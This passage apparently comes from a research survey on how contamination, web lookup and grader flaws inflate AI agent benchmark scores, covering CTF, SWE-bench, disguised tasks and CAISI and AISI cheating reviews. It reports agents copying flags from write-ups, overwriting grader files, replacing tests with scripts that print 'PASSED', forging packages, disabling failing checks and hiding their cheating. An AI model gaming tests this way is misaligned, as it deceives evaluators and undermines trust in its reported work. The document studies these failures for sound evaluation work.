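Another check is to compare a model's successful fixes with the originals. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tasks with newly written instructions for existing public code, reports similarity well below what copying from memory would produce. This is evidence against word-for-word recitation, but a model could remember the idea behind a fix and write its own code.

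*SWE Atlas* also mentions that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorization and left the suspect problems out of its headline scores. This removes many successes that came from memorization, but also some problems that the model could have solved without it.

Agents can sometimes succeed without memory or a search because the task itself contains the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a manual review of SWE-bench in which 32.67% of the successful fixes involved a solution already in the issue's text or comments.

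### Old hacking challenges and live ones

Solutions to past CTFs are published as write-ups. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, avoided these by entering agents in live competitions. Their software made all the agents look like one team and submitted only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents barely affected the contest.

One study tested three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in each of two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. The agents competed in five live competitions in 2025 and attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions between 2017 and 2023. They had three attempts at each challenge, each costing up to about $3. On average they solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones, and all six combinations of model and agent program did better on the old ones.

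Memory would explain this, because many write-ups of the old challenges were online before the models' training data ended. But the live challenges may have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions' difficulty weights on CTFtime, a website that tracks such events, and found them broadly similar. However, each weight describes a whole competition and is a poor guide to whether its challenges suit an AI agent. The researchers accept that they can't separate difficulty from contamination. The counts are also small, as the percentages imply that each combination solved between 9 and 17 of 176 live challenges. A finer comparison could match old and new challenges by the share of human teams that solved them.

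D-CIPHER's success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07% when it was given a web search tool. The logs contain 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of these the agent copied a flag from a website or another outside source, and in 8 it used a write-up. For one challenge, the agent installed a software package that accompanies the benchmark and read the flag from it.

These attempts could account for the entire improvement of 62 challenges. Across the three models, the two success rates correspond to 68 and 130 solved challenges out of 540. The attempts may account for less than that, because several may have been at the same challenge and the agent might have solved some of those challenges without cheating. Some of the searching was legitimate. On a challenge called "target_practice", the agent read about general attack techniques and then found the weakness in the program itself,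 although D-CIPHER also solved that challenge without web access. An evaluator could measure how much the cheating added by blocking the pages with solutions and leaving the rest of the web open.

In a third experiment, without web search, the researchers tried to stop the models from relying on memory with an instruction that began, "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." They ran it only with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. The success rate fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360).

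Lee and colleagues attribute much of this drop to contamination, but the instruction is a poor way to measure it. If the model also stopped using general techniques, such as how to break a common cipher, the drop overstates contamination. The drop could also understate it, since the instruction doesn't erase an answer from the model, which may use it anyway. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

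All three models were well behind the best by the time the paper appeared in 2026, so its ratios are a poor guide to current agents. A stronger agent needs a leaked flag less but is also better at finding one. The $3 limit also affects the ratios, because agents often failed by running out of money, and copying a flag costs much less than hacking.

### What happens when evaluators block the source

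The effect of looking answers up is easier to measure. Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult expert questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). For about 3% of the questions, the agents came across a copy of the test, with answers, on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset, and gave that one instead.

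The researchers first compared accuracy on questions whose answers an agent had found online with accuracy on the rest. Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on the first group in Humanity's Last Exam, but the agents did no better on that group in GPQA. Because the two groups may differ in difficulty, the researchers then blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, and this time Sonar Deep Research showed an effect on GPQA too. If the 15% means percentage points, access to the answers had added about half a point to the overall score.

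The researchers' check covered only Hugging Face, so it would have missed copies of the questions in papers, in blogs and on other sites. However, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hardly ever retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

Wang and colleagues extended this work in 2026 to six medical tests and a wider range of websites. They estimate that search-time contamination raised scores by up to 4%. For MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent they studied most closely found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. They also checked 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on medical board exams, and found that Gemini Deep Research had opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so searching of any kind added only two points.

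The effect was much larger for a programming agent. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model copied the developers' fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114.

| Test and agent | How often the agent found the answer | Effect of removing the source |
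| --- | --- | --- |
| Three question sets, Perplexity agents | About 3% of questions | About half a point off the overall score |
| MedQA, Gemini Deep Research | 60 of 100 questions | 2 points off (all web search removed) |
| SWE-bench Pro, a frontier model | 351 of 731 tasks | Up to 15.6 points off |

Gemini found a larger share of the answers than the programming agent did, but its score rose far less as a result because it already had the medical knowledge. An evaluator who reported only how often each agent found answers would have wrongly suggested that Gemini's score owed more to them.

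Even the figure of 114 lost successes needs some care, because some tests accepted only the developers' own way of writing a fix. A copied fix would pass those tests where a correct original one failed. Chance also changes results from run to run, though probably not by much. Dan and colleagues describe a similar repair of the benchmark by another team. Blocking leaks there turned 186 of one model's successes into failures, while 15 failures became successes.

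SWE-bench Pro also had leaks in its own files. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) warns that the public files can include later versions of a project that contain the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding models copying solutions from a project's history.

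Dan and colleagues removed that history, cut off all network access except to the model itself, and repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642. With open network access, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs and downloaded the project in question in 25 of them. But looking up answers can't have added more than about 0.6 points to its score, because it solved nearly every task without that access.

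### What blocking cannot remove

The 99.4% may still partly reflect remembered answers. The developers' fixes were all public before the models came out, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions stop agents from looking up answers but not from remembering them.

Memory also affects scores on tests meant to measure searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that, without any tools, agents could answer up to 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a popular test of web research. When they had web access, more than half of their searches started from their own guesses instead of leads they had found. Such agents may be good at checking their guesses but much worse at finding new information.

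The closest an evaluator can get to blocking a model's memory is to give it new tasks. These may be harder or easier than the old ones, a problem Lee and colleagues ran into with live CTFs. Without a well-matched comparison, an evaluator can only set wide limits on how much memory adds to a score. If a model remembers details of the fixes for 18% of SWE-bench Verified and solves all of those problems, memory added between 0 and 18 points to its score.

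## What happens when agents' tasks are disguised?

Evaluators who replace old tasks with new ones can't easily tell whether the new ones are equally difficult. A disguised copy of an old task partly avoids this problem, because the solution to the original still works. Researchers have disguised the descriptions, code and tool names in agents' tasks. Agents have usually coped well with new names in the code or a reworded description. They did much worse when the disguise also created a lot of extra work, and strong models still make mistakes with renamed tools when they get only one try.

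### Machine-learning competitions with their origins hidden

The first large trial was *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, October 2024), which turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test for agents. Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given set of data. An agent gets a competition's description and data, and has 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions. It earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human competitors, which means the top 10% in the largest competitions.

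Winners often explain their methods on Kaggle, so a language model may have been trained on those explanations. To make the competitions harder to recognize, the researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text an agent did not strictly need. They then ran GPT-4o ten times on the rewritten versions, using AIDE, agent software designed for this kind of competition. GPT-4o won a medal in 8.4% of its attempts, compared with 8.5% with the original descriptions.

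In a second check, the researchers estimated how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition by measuring the probabilities it assigned to the text of the competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they saw in training. GPT-4o did no better in the competitions that seemed more familiar.

We can learn little about stronger agents from these results. GPT-4o won so few medals that the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. The standard errors were 1.0 points for the rewritten descriptions and 0.6 for the originals, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a rise of 2.2 points to a fall of 2.4, which would be a loss of more than a quarter of its medals.

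A weak agent may also be unable to use what it remembers. GPT-4o produced a valid submission in only about 55% of its attempts, and knowing how somebody won doesn't much help an agent that can't get its code to run. In the formula for inflation, *e* × (*a* − *b*), its success rate with a remembered method (*a*) may have been hardly higher than without one (*b*). A stronger agent could carry out the method, so the same memory might help it win many more medals. Chan and colleagues don't guarantee that their result will hold for later models.

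The disguise was also incomplete, because the researchers rewrote the descriptions but not the data. A model familiar with a competition might still recognize it from the files.

### An idea from software testing

Programmers have long used a technique something like disguise, called metamorphic testing, to find bugs. They often don't know what a program's correct output is, but they may know how the output should respond to a change in the input. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two towns. A tester may not know the right distance, but if every road runs both ways, the distance should be the same in both directions. If the program gives two different distances, it has a bug.

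A good way to test a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer, is to add lines that will never run and compile the code again. If the new version behaves differently from the old one, the compiler has a bug. Disguised planning problems rely on the same kind of rule, since a plan that works must still work after it is renamed.

But a failed metamorphic test proves less about an agent than about a compiler. A correct compiler must treat two equivalent versions of a program alike, so any difference in behaviour proves a bug. An agent that solved the first version of a task by reasoning may still fail the second through bad luck or because the second takes more work.

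### Twenty-four versions of each hacking challenge

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest trial of disguise on agents so far. In it, researchers from Imperial College London and AISI applied metamorphic testing to capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). Their software, Evolve-CTF, takes a challenge written in Python and produces a family of 24 versions. Every change is a semantics-preserving transformation, which alters how the code looks but not what it does, so the method that recovers the flag in the original works in every version.

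Evolve-CTF can change a challenge's code in three ways. It can give variables, functions and classes random new names. It can insert loops, conditional statements, functions, comments or all four, without affecting the result. It can also run the code through an obfuscator, a third-party program that makes code very hard to read. An evaluator can choose one of the five insertion options or none, with or without renaming and with or without the obfuscator, which gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions.

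The researchers used 16 challenges, 2 from Cybench and 14 from InterCode, another public collection. In some, the agent has to decrypt a message, and in most it has to modify a program so that it reveals the flag. Three require little more than running a program. Evolve-CTF replayed the known solution on each version to confirm that the solution still worked. The researchers had to drop several InterCode challenges, some because they came without a solution that a program could run.

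The researchers tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. They ran four of these a second time with a high reasoning setting, which makes 13 configurations. Each agent could use a command line and run Python, and had up to 200,000 tokens and three chances to submit the flag. Each configuration ran five times on every version, for a total of 24,960 runs, or 1,040 for each type of version. The table shows the percentage of runs that found the flag.

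| Change to the code | Original names | Renamed | Points lost by renaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.0 | 97.3 | 0.7 |
| Comments inserted | 97.0 | 96.1 | 0.9 |
| Conditional statements inserted | 95.1 | 91.0 | 4.1 |
| Functions inserted | 94.3 | 89.4 | 4.9 |
| Loops inserted | 88.5 | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| All four combined | 64.0 | 55.7 | 8.3 |
| Obfuscator | 28.4 | 27.1 | 1.3 |

The combination was much harder than any one insertion, even though Evolve-CTF limited it to keep the total length of the code comparable. The obfuscator was harder still. Renaming alone made almost no difference, and Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the models are highly robust to it.

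The three simplest challenges make the disguises look less harmful than they were. Agents nearly always solved these three, because running the programs revealed the flag even after the code was disguised. If we assume that agents solved them every time, their success rate on the other 13 was about 98% with the original code, 56% with the combined insertions, 45% with those insertions and new names, and 12% with the obfuscator.

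### What a starting score of 98% can hide

The last column of the table suggests that names can matter. Renaming lowered performance by less than one point when the rest of the code stayed the same, but by 8.3 points when the code also contained all four insertions. The obfuscator is an exception because it changes all the names itself, so renaming the code first adds little.

One explanation is that names help an agent find the important parts of a program among a lot of irrelevant code. An agent can read all of a short, clean program, so it doesn't need this help.

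Another explanation is a ceiling effect. An agent that solves a challenge easily may still succeed when the challenge becomes considerably harder. Comparing the odds, the number of successes for each failure, allows for this. Renaming lowered the odds from 49 to 36 in otherwise unchanged code and from about 1.8 to 1.3 in code with the combined insertions, a fall of a little over a quarter in each case. So the harm may be similar, but harder to see when nearly every run succeeds. The comparison is rough, because there were only about 21 failures with the original code and 28 after renaming, a difference that could be due to chance.

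The researchers created this ceiling when they chose the challenges. They tested the Python challenges in both collections on four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept only those that the models could solve reliably. That left 2 of Cybench's 18 Python challenges and 19 of InterCode's 20. The choice was reasonable, since a disguise can't lower a score that is already zero. But it excluded challenges at the edge of a model's ability, where a little extra difficulty could turn a success into a failure. Dangerous-capability evaluations often depend on such challenges, because these evaluations are meant to find out whether a model has just become able to do something.

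The small loss from renaming is therefore good evidence that the models did not need the original names to solve easy challenges, but we can't assume that renaming would have as little effect on hard CTF challenges.

### Too little understanding or too few tokens?

The larger drops are also hard to interpret. In the experiment, 97.9% of failures happened because the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens. In another 1.1%, the agent submitted three wrong flags, and in the remaining 1% it reached InterCode's limit of 50 messages. Honarvar and colleagues take this to mean that the disguises seldom caused logical errors and mostly made the tasks take more work.

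The limit was generous for the original challenges but may have been too low for the disguised ones. AISI found that models solved some of its other cyber tasks only with at least 10 million tokens, 50 times the limit. If a budget of a million tokens would have restored most of the successes, an evaluator who blamed retrieval for the fall in the success rate from 98% to 64% could be badly wrong.

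However, an agent that has no idea what to do may also keep trying until its tokens run out, so knowing that 97.9% of failures ended at the limit doesn't tell us how many of those agents were close to a solution. The researchers examined two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at the same obfuscated challenge. In both, the model quickly worked out how to make the code readable again and wrote a script to do it. In one attempt, the script worked and the model found the flag fairly easily. In the other, the script contained a syntax error, and the model tried several other approaches before correcting it, by which time it had too few tokens left. This failure had nothing to do with memory, but it is only one example. Rerunning the failed attempts with a larger token budget would show how common such cases are, although the researchers say it would be expensive.

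Agents did more work when the disguise was harder. Across all models, they ran 4,440 commands on the original challenges, 4,535 (2% more) on the renamed ones and 8,776 (nearly double the original number) on those with the combined insertions. In the code with insertions, agents relied heavily on text search to find the relevant lines.

A high reasoning setting made little difference. It helped GPT-5.1 somewhat, slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max, and hardly affected Kimi K2. Long reasoning had helped o1 a great deal with disguised planning problems, but when reasoning and commands share one token budget, a model that reasons more has fewer tokens left for trying things out.

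The drop in performance with the obfuscator is hard to interpret for another reason. If a challenge requires reading the code, an agent must first make the obfuscated code readable, which takes an additional skill. A human expert who had honestly solved the original might fail at this step. The drop is therefore very weak evidence of how the agent solved the original.

### What the two trials could not rule out

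MLE-bench and Evolve-CTF disguised only part of each task. MLE-bench changed the description but kept the data. Evolve-CTF changed the code but kept the instructions to the agent, so a model might recognize a challenge from its instructions and recall a published solution.

A memorized flag would be an even more direct shortcut if it still worked in every version of a challenge. The obfuscator's effect is some evidence that agents rarely had this shortcut. The obfuscator hid the code but left the instructions unchanged, so a model that could recall the flag from the instructions should have kept succeeding, but agents succeeded only about 12% of the time outside the three simplest challenges. They could still have remembered the method and been unable to apply it to code they couldn't read.

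An evaluator could close these gaps by rewriting the instructions, changing the code and generating a new flag for each version. This would disguise every part of the task that a model might recognize, although the type of flaw would stay the same.

### Tools with unfamiliar names

Each tool an agent uses normally comes with a name, a description and a list of the inputs, or arguments, it needs. Renaming tools shows whether an agent reads the descriptions or relies on names it knows. In an early test, *RoTBench* (2024), models chose tools in five environments with increasing noise in the names of tools and arguments. The researchers found that the models relied mainly on these names rather than on the documentation. The test covered a single round of tool use, so it did not show whether a model could correct a mistake after seeing an error message.

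In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues at IBM (2025) gave agents up to ten turns to answer questions about databases on subjects such as schools and football, along with tools for finding the answers. They then replaced every tool's name with a label such as `FUNC_1` and every argument's name with one such as `ARG_1`, but kept the descriptions.

The effect of renaming depended heavily on the type of tool. In one version of the test, each tool had a specific purpose, such as getting the proportion of free school meals in a given county, and performance fell by only 3%. In the other two versions, agents had to combine general operations such as filtering and sorting, and almost every attempt failed after the renaming. Elder and colleagues think the specific tools' descriptions gave agents enough information to do without names, while the general tools' descriptions were harder to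 interpret.

That is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways too. Questions with specific tools needed one call, while those with general tools needed almost three on average, which gave the agents more chances to go wrong. Even with the usual names, the agents completed only 5% to 17% of the longer tasks, depending on the model and version, so their near-total failure with disguised names meant losing rather few successes. The agents used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old, and a current model might do much better.

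A third test found no loss. In *EO-Gym*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to analyse satellite images using 35 specialized tools. They then renamed all the tools that the model could see. On 1,436 test questions, its chance of answering correctly at least once in three attempts was 74% with the original names and 75% with the new ones. It also made about the same number of tool calls.

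This result contrasts sharply with that of the small planner Huang and colleagues trained, which never solved a disguised problem and kept using words from its training. But renaming a tool in a list changes less than renaming everything in a planning problem, because the questions and images stay the same. Ma and colleagues' model also saw only tools relevant to the task, which made it easier to choose the right one. They didn't test renaming on any other model, so it is unclear whether their training made the difference.

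### When a habit is stronger than the description

The most recent test, from December 2026, shows that renamed tools can still mislead strong models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 requests, each with a list of up to ten tools that included the right one. In one version, they changed only the right tool's name, for example from `book_flight` to `trip_reservation`, and kept its accurate description. In another, they kept the name and reworded the description. The table shows how often models chose a wrong tool or one that did not exist.

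| Model | Usual name and description | New name | New description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% |

Changing the name hurt performance more than changing the description in all four models, and it made GPT-6.1 Sol's errors five times as common. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning and allowed them only one turn, so agents that reason and get feedback would probably make fewer mistakes.

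To look for the cause, Qi and colleagues also gave six open models 300 requests without any list of tools, and asked each model ten times per request which tool to call. A model had a strong habit on a request if it nearly always gave the same name. They then tested the models with real tools that had a different name and a reworded description. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly 18% of the time for the fifth of requests with the weakest habits, and 79% of the time for the fifth with the strongest. When the real tool matched the habit, the error rate was about 5% or 6% however strong the habit was.

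This experiment explains what went wrong much better than a drop in the score alone. The models had learned which names usually go with which requests, and they sometimes followed those associations instead of the list they were given. This is a form of dependence on training text, but it doesn't mean the models had seen the test's answers, so an evaluator would be wrong to treat the drop as a sign of contamination.

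Changing names can also raise a score. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) noticed that small models often call plausible-sounding tools that don't exist. They showed each model a tool's description, asked it many times to suggest a name, and renamed the tool using a typical suggestion. On RoTBench, Llama 3.1 8B then chose the right tool for 68.6% of requests, up from 58.1%. In an analysis of errors, calls to nonexistent tools fell by 80%.

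Good elicitation in a dangerous-capability evaluation therefore includes giving tools familiar names. An attacker who builds an agent can give its tools whatever names the model works best with. If evaluators use odd names, they may underestimate what the attacker could get the model to do.

### Why agents may cope better with new names

GPT-4 failed at almost every disguised Blocksworld problem, while agents with newer models did almost as well on easy CTFs after researchers renamed the code. Better models must account for some of this difference, but the CTFs also give agents several advantages.

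First, renaming a program leaves many of its words unchanged. Evolve-CTF changed the names that the challenge's author had made up, but it could not change Python's vocabulary or the names of standard functions without breaking the code. In one run on a renamed challenge with the combined insertions, DeepSeek V3.2 searched for some standard functions and read the lines around them to find the relevant part. The misleading version of Blocksworld gave every fact and action a new name, so models had no unchanged names to guide them.

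Second, an agent can find out what something does by trying it, for example by running a function with a meaningless name and looking at the result. A model that has to write a whole plan in one answer must work out the effect of every action in its reasoning and remember what each strange name stands for. An agent can leave some of this work to the computer, which runs a program the same way whatever names it uses.

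Third, an agent can sometimes correct its mistakes. One wrong step ruins a plan, but an agent that calls a nonexistent tool will usually get an error message and can try again. If GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong tool 19.6% of the time and its second choice were independent of its first, it would be wrong twice in a row only about 4% of the time. In practice the choices are not independent, because a strong habit may lead it to repeat the mistake. Some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, also can't be undone.

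Feedback has helped with disguised planning problems too, although DeepSeek-R1 gained far more from it than GPT-4 did. The agents in Live API-Bench could see the results of their calls but still failed almost completely with renamed general tools. Being able to experiment does little for a model that doesn't know what to try or can't interpret the result.

None of these studies isolated the benefit of experimenting. An evaluator could do so by giving one model the same original and renamed challenges under two conditions, once allowed to run code and once allowed only to read it. If experimenting helps agents cope with disguises, renaming should lower the model's score more when it can only read. The challenges would have to be hard enough that the model didn't solve nearly all of them, and the token budget large enough that the model rarely ran out.

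## Can an agent's success be checked as strictly as a plan?

When a model produces a plan, a program can decide with certainty whether the plan works. When an agent submits a flag or a code fix, the evaluator can usually check the result but not how the agent got it. Careful task design and a review of the agent's logs can make the check stricter, but some verdicts still depend on judgement.

### How VAL checks a plan

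Most of the planning results rely on VAL, a validator that checked several thousand plans at the 2002 International Planning Competition. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) defines a valid plan in terms of the states it passes through. The validator starts from the initial state and takes the actions in order, checking each one's preconditions before applying its effects. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds.

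Suppose a model tackles the Sussman anomaly but forgets that C is sitting on A. It proposes four steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. `pick-up b` | Hand empty; B on the table; B clear | Yes | B in the hand |
| 2. `stack b c` | B in the hand; C clear | Yes | B on C; hand empty |
| 3. `pick-up a` | Hand empty; A on the table; A clear | No, because C is on A | Plan rejected |
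| 4. `stack a b` | A in the hand; B clear | Not checked | |

By default, VAL reports only that the plan failed. In detailed mode, it also identifies step 3 and reports that `clear a` needs to be true, but it doesn't suggest an action that would make it true. GPT-4 received this kind of feedback when it retried the problems it had failed. If every step had been possible but the plan had stopped with A still on the table, VAL would have rejected it at the goal test.

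Now suppose another model puts C on B, takes it off again, and only then follows the usual plan:

`unstack c a`, `stack c b`, `unstack c b`, `put-down c`, `pick-up b`, `stack b c`, `pick-up a`, `stack a b`

The detour is pointless, but all eight steps are possible and they reach the goal, so VAL accepts the plan. A grader that compared it with the six-step solution would reject it. VAL needs no reference solution, so it can also check plans that would be tedious to check by hand. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved one lift problem with a plan of 1,729 steps.

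### Why the verdict is so reliable

A validator can be this strict only if everyone agrees on what the rules mean. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, credit the 2002 competition with settling the meaning of the version of the planning language it used. Under that agreement, the domain and task files contain everything needed to check a plan. A fact missing from the initial state is false, and an action changes only the facts listed in its effects.

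VAL can't check whether the files describe the world correctly. If someone left `clear` out of the preconditions of `pick-up`, VAL would accept the faulty four-step plan. The final state would have A on B, B on C and C still on A, which is physically impossible, but the goal would hold because it includes only the first two facts.

VAL itself seems trustworthy. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) describes another validator, whose core has a mathematical proof of correctness. In the study's tests, the two programs agreed on every case, and the new one never took more than one second per plan. According to the paper, however, VAL can reject valid plans with timed actions if the user sets its time tolerance too high.

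*Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) shows that a completely general validator for PDDL+, a richer planning language with continuous processes and events, would have to solve the halting problem. That means predicting whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can do in every case. An agent works on a real computer where it can write and run almost any program, so we shouldn't expect a general validator for agents either.

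### Flags, tests and final states

An agent's environment already enforces preconditions, since an impossible command fails. The difficulty is mostly with the goal, because a grader can often check only for a sign of what the evaluator wants.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two conditions for a sound test. Under *outcome validity*, the grader reports a success exactly when the agent has completed the task. Under *task validity*, an agent can complete the task exactly when it has the ability the test is meant to measure. VAL ensures only outcome validity. It accepts a memorized plan that solves the problem, so planning researchers also need to disguise the problems.

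Agents' graders can fail on both conditions. Most of these examples come from Zhu and colleagues:

| What the grader checks | Wrong work that passed | Right work that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, such as a flag or an answer | On a few customer-service tasks in τ-bench, an agent could pass by printing the entire database | Graders that assumed a particular answer format scored models 5.3% too low |
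| Tests of code | KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overestimated correctness by 31 points because its tests varied the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Some SWE-bench tests required names that the task never mentioned |
| Final state of a system | An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks | Changes to websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, lowering one agent's score by 28 points |

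In the airline tasks that the idle agent passed, the request is impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. A good agent should look up the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but the idle agent also leaves it unchanged without ever reading the request. The idle agent scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

A flag is harder to fake than an unchanged database. Every model CAISI examined tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. If a flag is long and random, an agent that submits it must have found it rather than guessed it, though not necessarily by hacking.

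Where the grader runs also matters. In SWE-Lancer, a test based on paid programming jobs, agents could overwrite the grader's test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. Dan and colleagues found a similar weakness in SWE-bench Pro, where the grader ran on the machine that the agent had just used. An agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Some agents that couldn't download a software package forged one, and their solutions passed. The researchers now copy only the agent's code changes to a clean machine and run the tests there. Those forgeries failed under the new setup.

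### What CAISI found in its own logs

In December 2025, CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in logs from its past evaluations. Several language models searched the logs, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating. Cheating here means any solution that defeats the purpose of the test. NIST explains that the validity of a score depends on the evaluator's intention, not the model's.

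On Cybench's 40 challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge with a flag or walkthrough from the web, one such case for o3, and none for the other models. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix, and o4-mini passed the tests on five tasks with changes that would not have worked as real repairs. In one of these, o4-mini switched off a failing check in the program. The five tasks added one percentage point to its score.

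The results for CVE-Bench were more worrying. Its tasks ask an agent to attack a server through a specific, published flaw, and a grader checks the server for an effect such as a new file or a crash. On CAISI's private 15-task version of the test, several models produced the effect without using the flaw. For example, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

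Flooding a server takes little skill and doesn't show whether GPT-4o could exploit the flaw, though someone who cares only about harm might count it as a success because it is a real form of attack. CAISI has since added a rule that the agent must use the flaw described in the task. But under this rule, an agent that broke in through a different flaw, unknown to anyone, would also fail. An evaluator should record that result separately, because it would be more alarming than the intended solution.

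AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating on cyber tasks sometimes tried to cheat, though failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Asking the models about it afterwards didn't help much, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

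### Where 1,056 flags came from

CAISI's review looked for cheating, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining flags came from a successful attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to trace every flag to its source with a system called CTF-ABACUS. They applied it to 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four collections, made by six models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

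For each attempt, a program puts the agent's commands and their output in order and finds where the flag first appears. A language model judge then identifies the first step, if any, at which the agent exploited the target. A flag that the target reveals after this step counts as a genuine solution. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, and human experts decided how it got there.

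After the researchers had set aside 47 attempts that they couldn't evaluate, 1,056 flags remained. Their published figures imply this breakdown:

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target, after a demonstrated attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| The agent's reasoning, where experts confirmed that it had worked out the flag | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target, without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
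| The agent's memory | 9 | 0.9% |
| An outside source, such as a write-up | 8 | 0.8% |
| A leak in the run, a lucky guess or an unclear source | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of flags with a demonstrated attack behind them ranged from 62% to 87% across collections. When the researchers counted only these flags, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. These must be percentage points, because the 286 excluded flags are about 21% of the attempts but 27% of the flags.

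That correction is too harsh because it counts the 115 flags that agents worked out in their reasoning as failures. An agent that decrypts a message without running a program has still decrypted it. If these flags count as successes, the average drop shrinks from about 21 points to 12.

Some of the 151 flags without a demonstrated attack may also be legitimate. A beginner's challenge may require only searching a program for readable text. Milner and colleagues point out that the same search can be honest analysis in one challenge and a lucky find in another. The correction was largest for the InterCode collection, at 29.8 points. Honarvar and colleagues took three challenges from this collection that can be solved by doing little more than running a program.

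### How often memory was the shortcut

Of the 171 flags with neither a demonstrated attack nor a confirmed derivation, only nine (about 5%) came from memory. Exposed flags outnumbered remembered and looked-up flags combined by almost nine to one. Even if agents could not have solved any of those nine challenges honestly, remembered flags raised the average score by less than one percentage point. An evaluator who checks only for contamination would miss most of the shortcuts.

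But CTF-ABACUS can detect only the crudest use of memory, which is reciting a remembered flag. If an agent remembers a solution from a published write-up and carries out the attack, CTF-ABACUS counts the flag as genuine because it appears after a demonstrated attack. The figures therefore show that agents rarely recited flags, but they don't measure how often agents remembered solutions.

Looking things up was rare here too, but how often agents do it depends heavily on their tools. When Lee and colleagues gave the same agent software, D-CIPHER, a web search tool, they recorded many more copied flags.

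Both cases that Milner and colleagues describe in detail began with a technical fault. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine. It called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it found the organizers' write-up and took the flag from there. Neither flag is evidence of hacking, but the attempts shouldn't be marked as failures either, because the agents had no working target. An evaluator should repair such challenges and run them again.

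### How far to trust a model as judge

Milner and colleagues tried a simpler check without a judge, which searched for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags as suspicious, but also 28.2% of those with a demonstrated attack, so it was useless for telling the two apart. The meaning of a command depends on what the agent has already done and seen.

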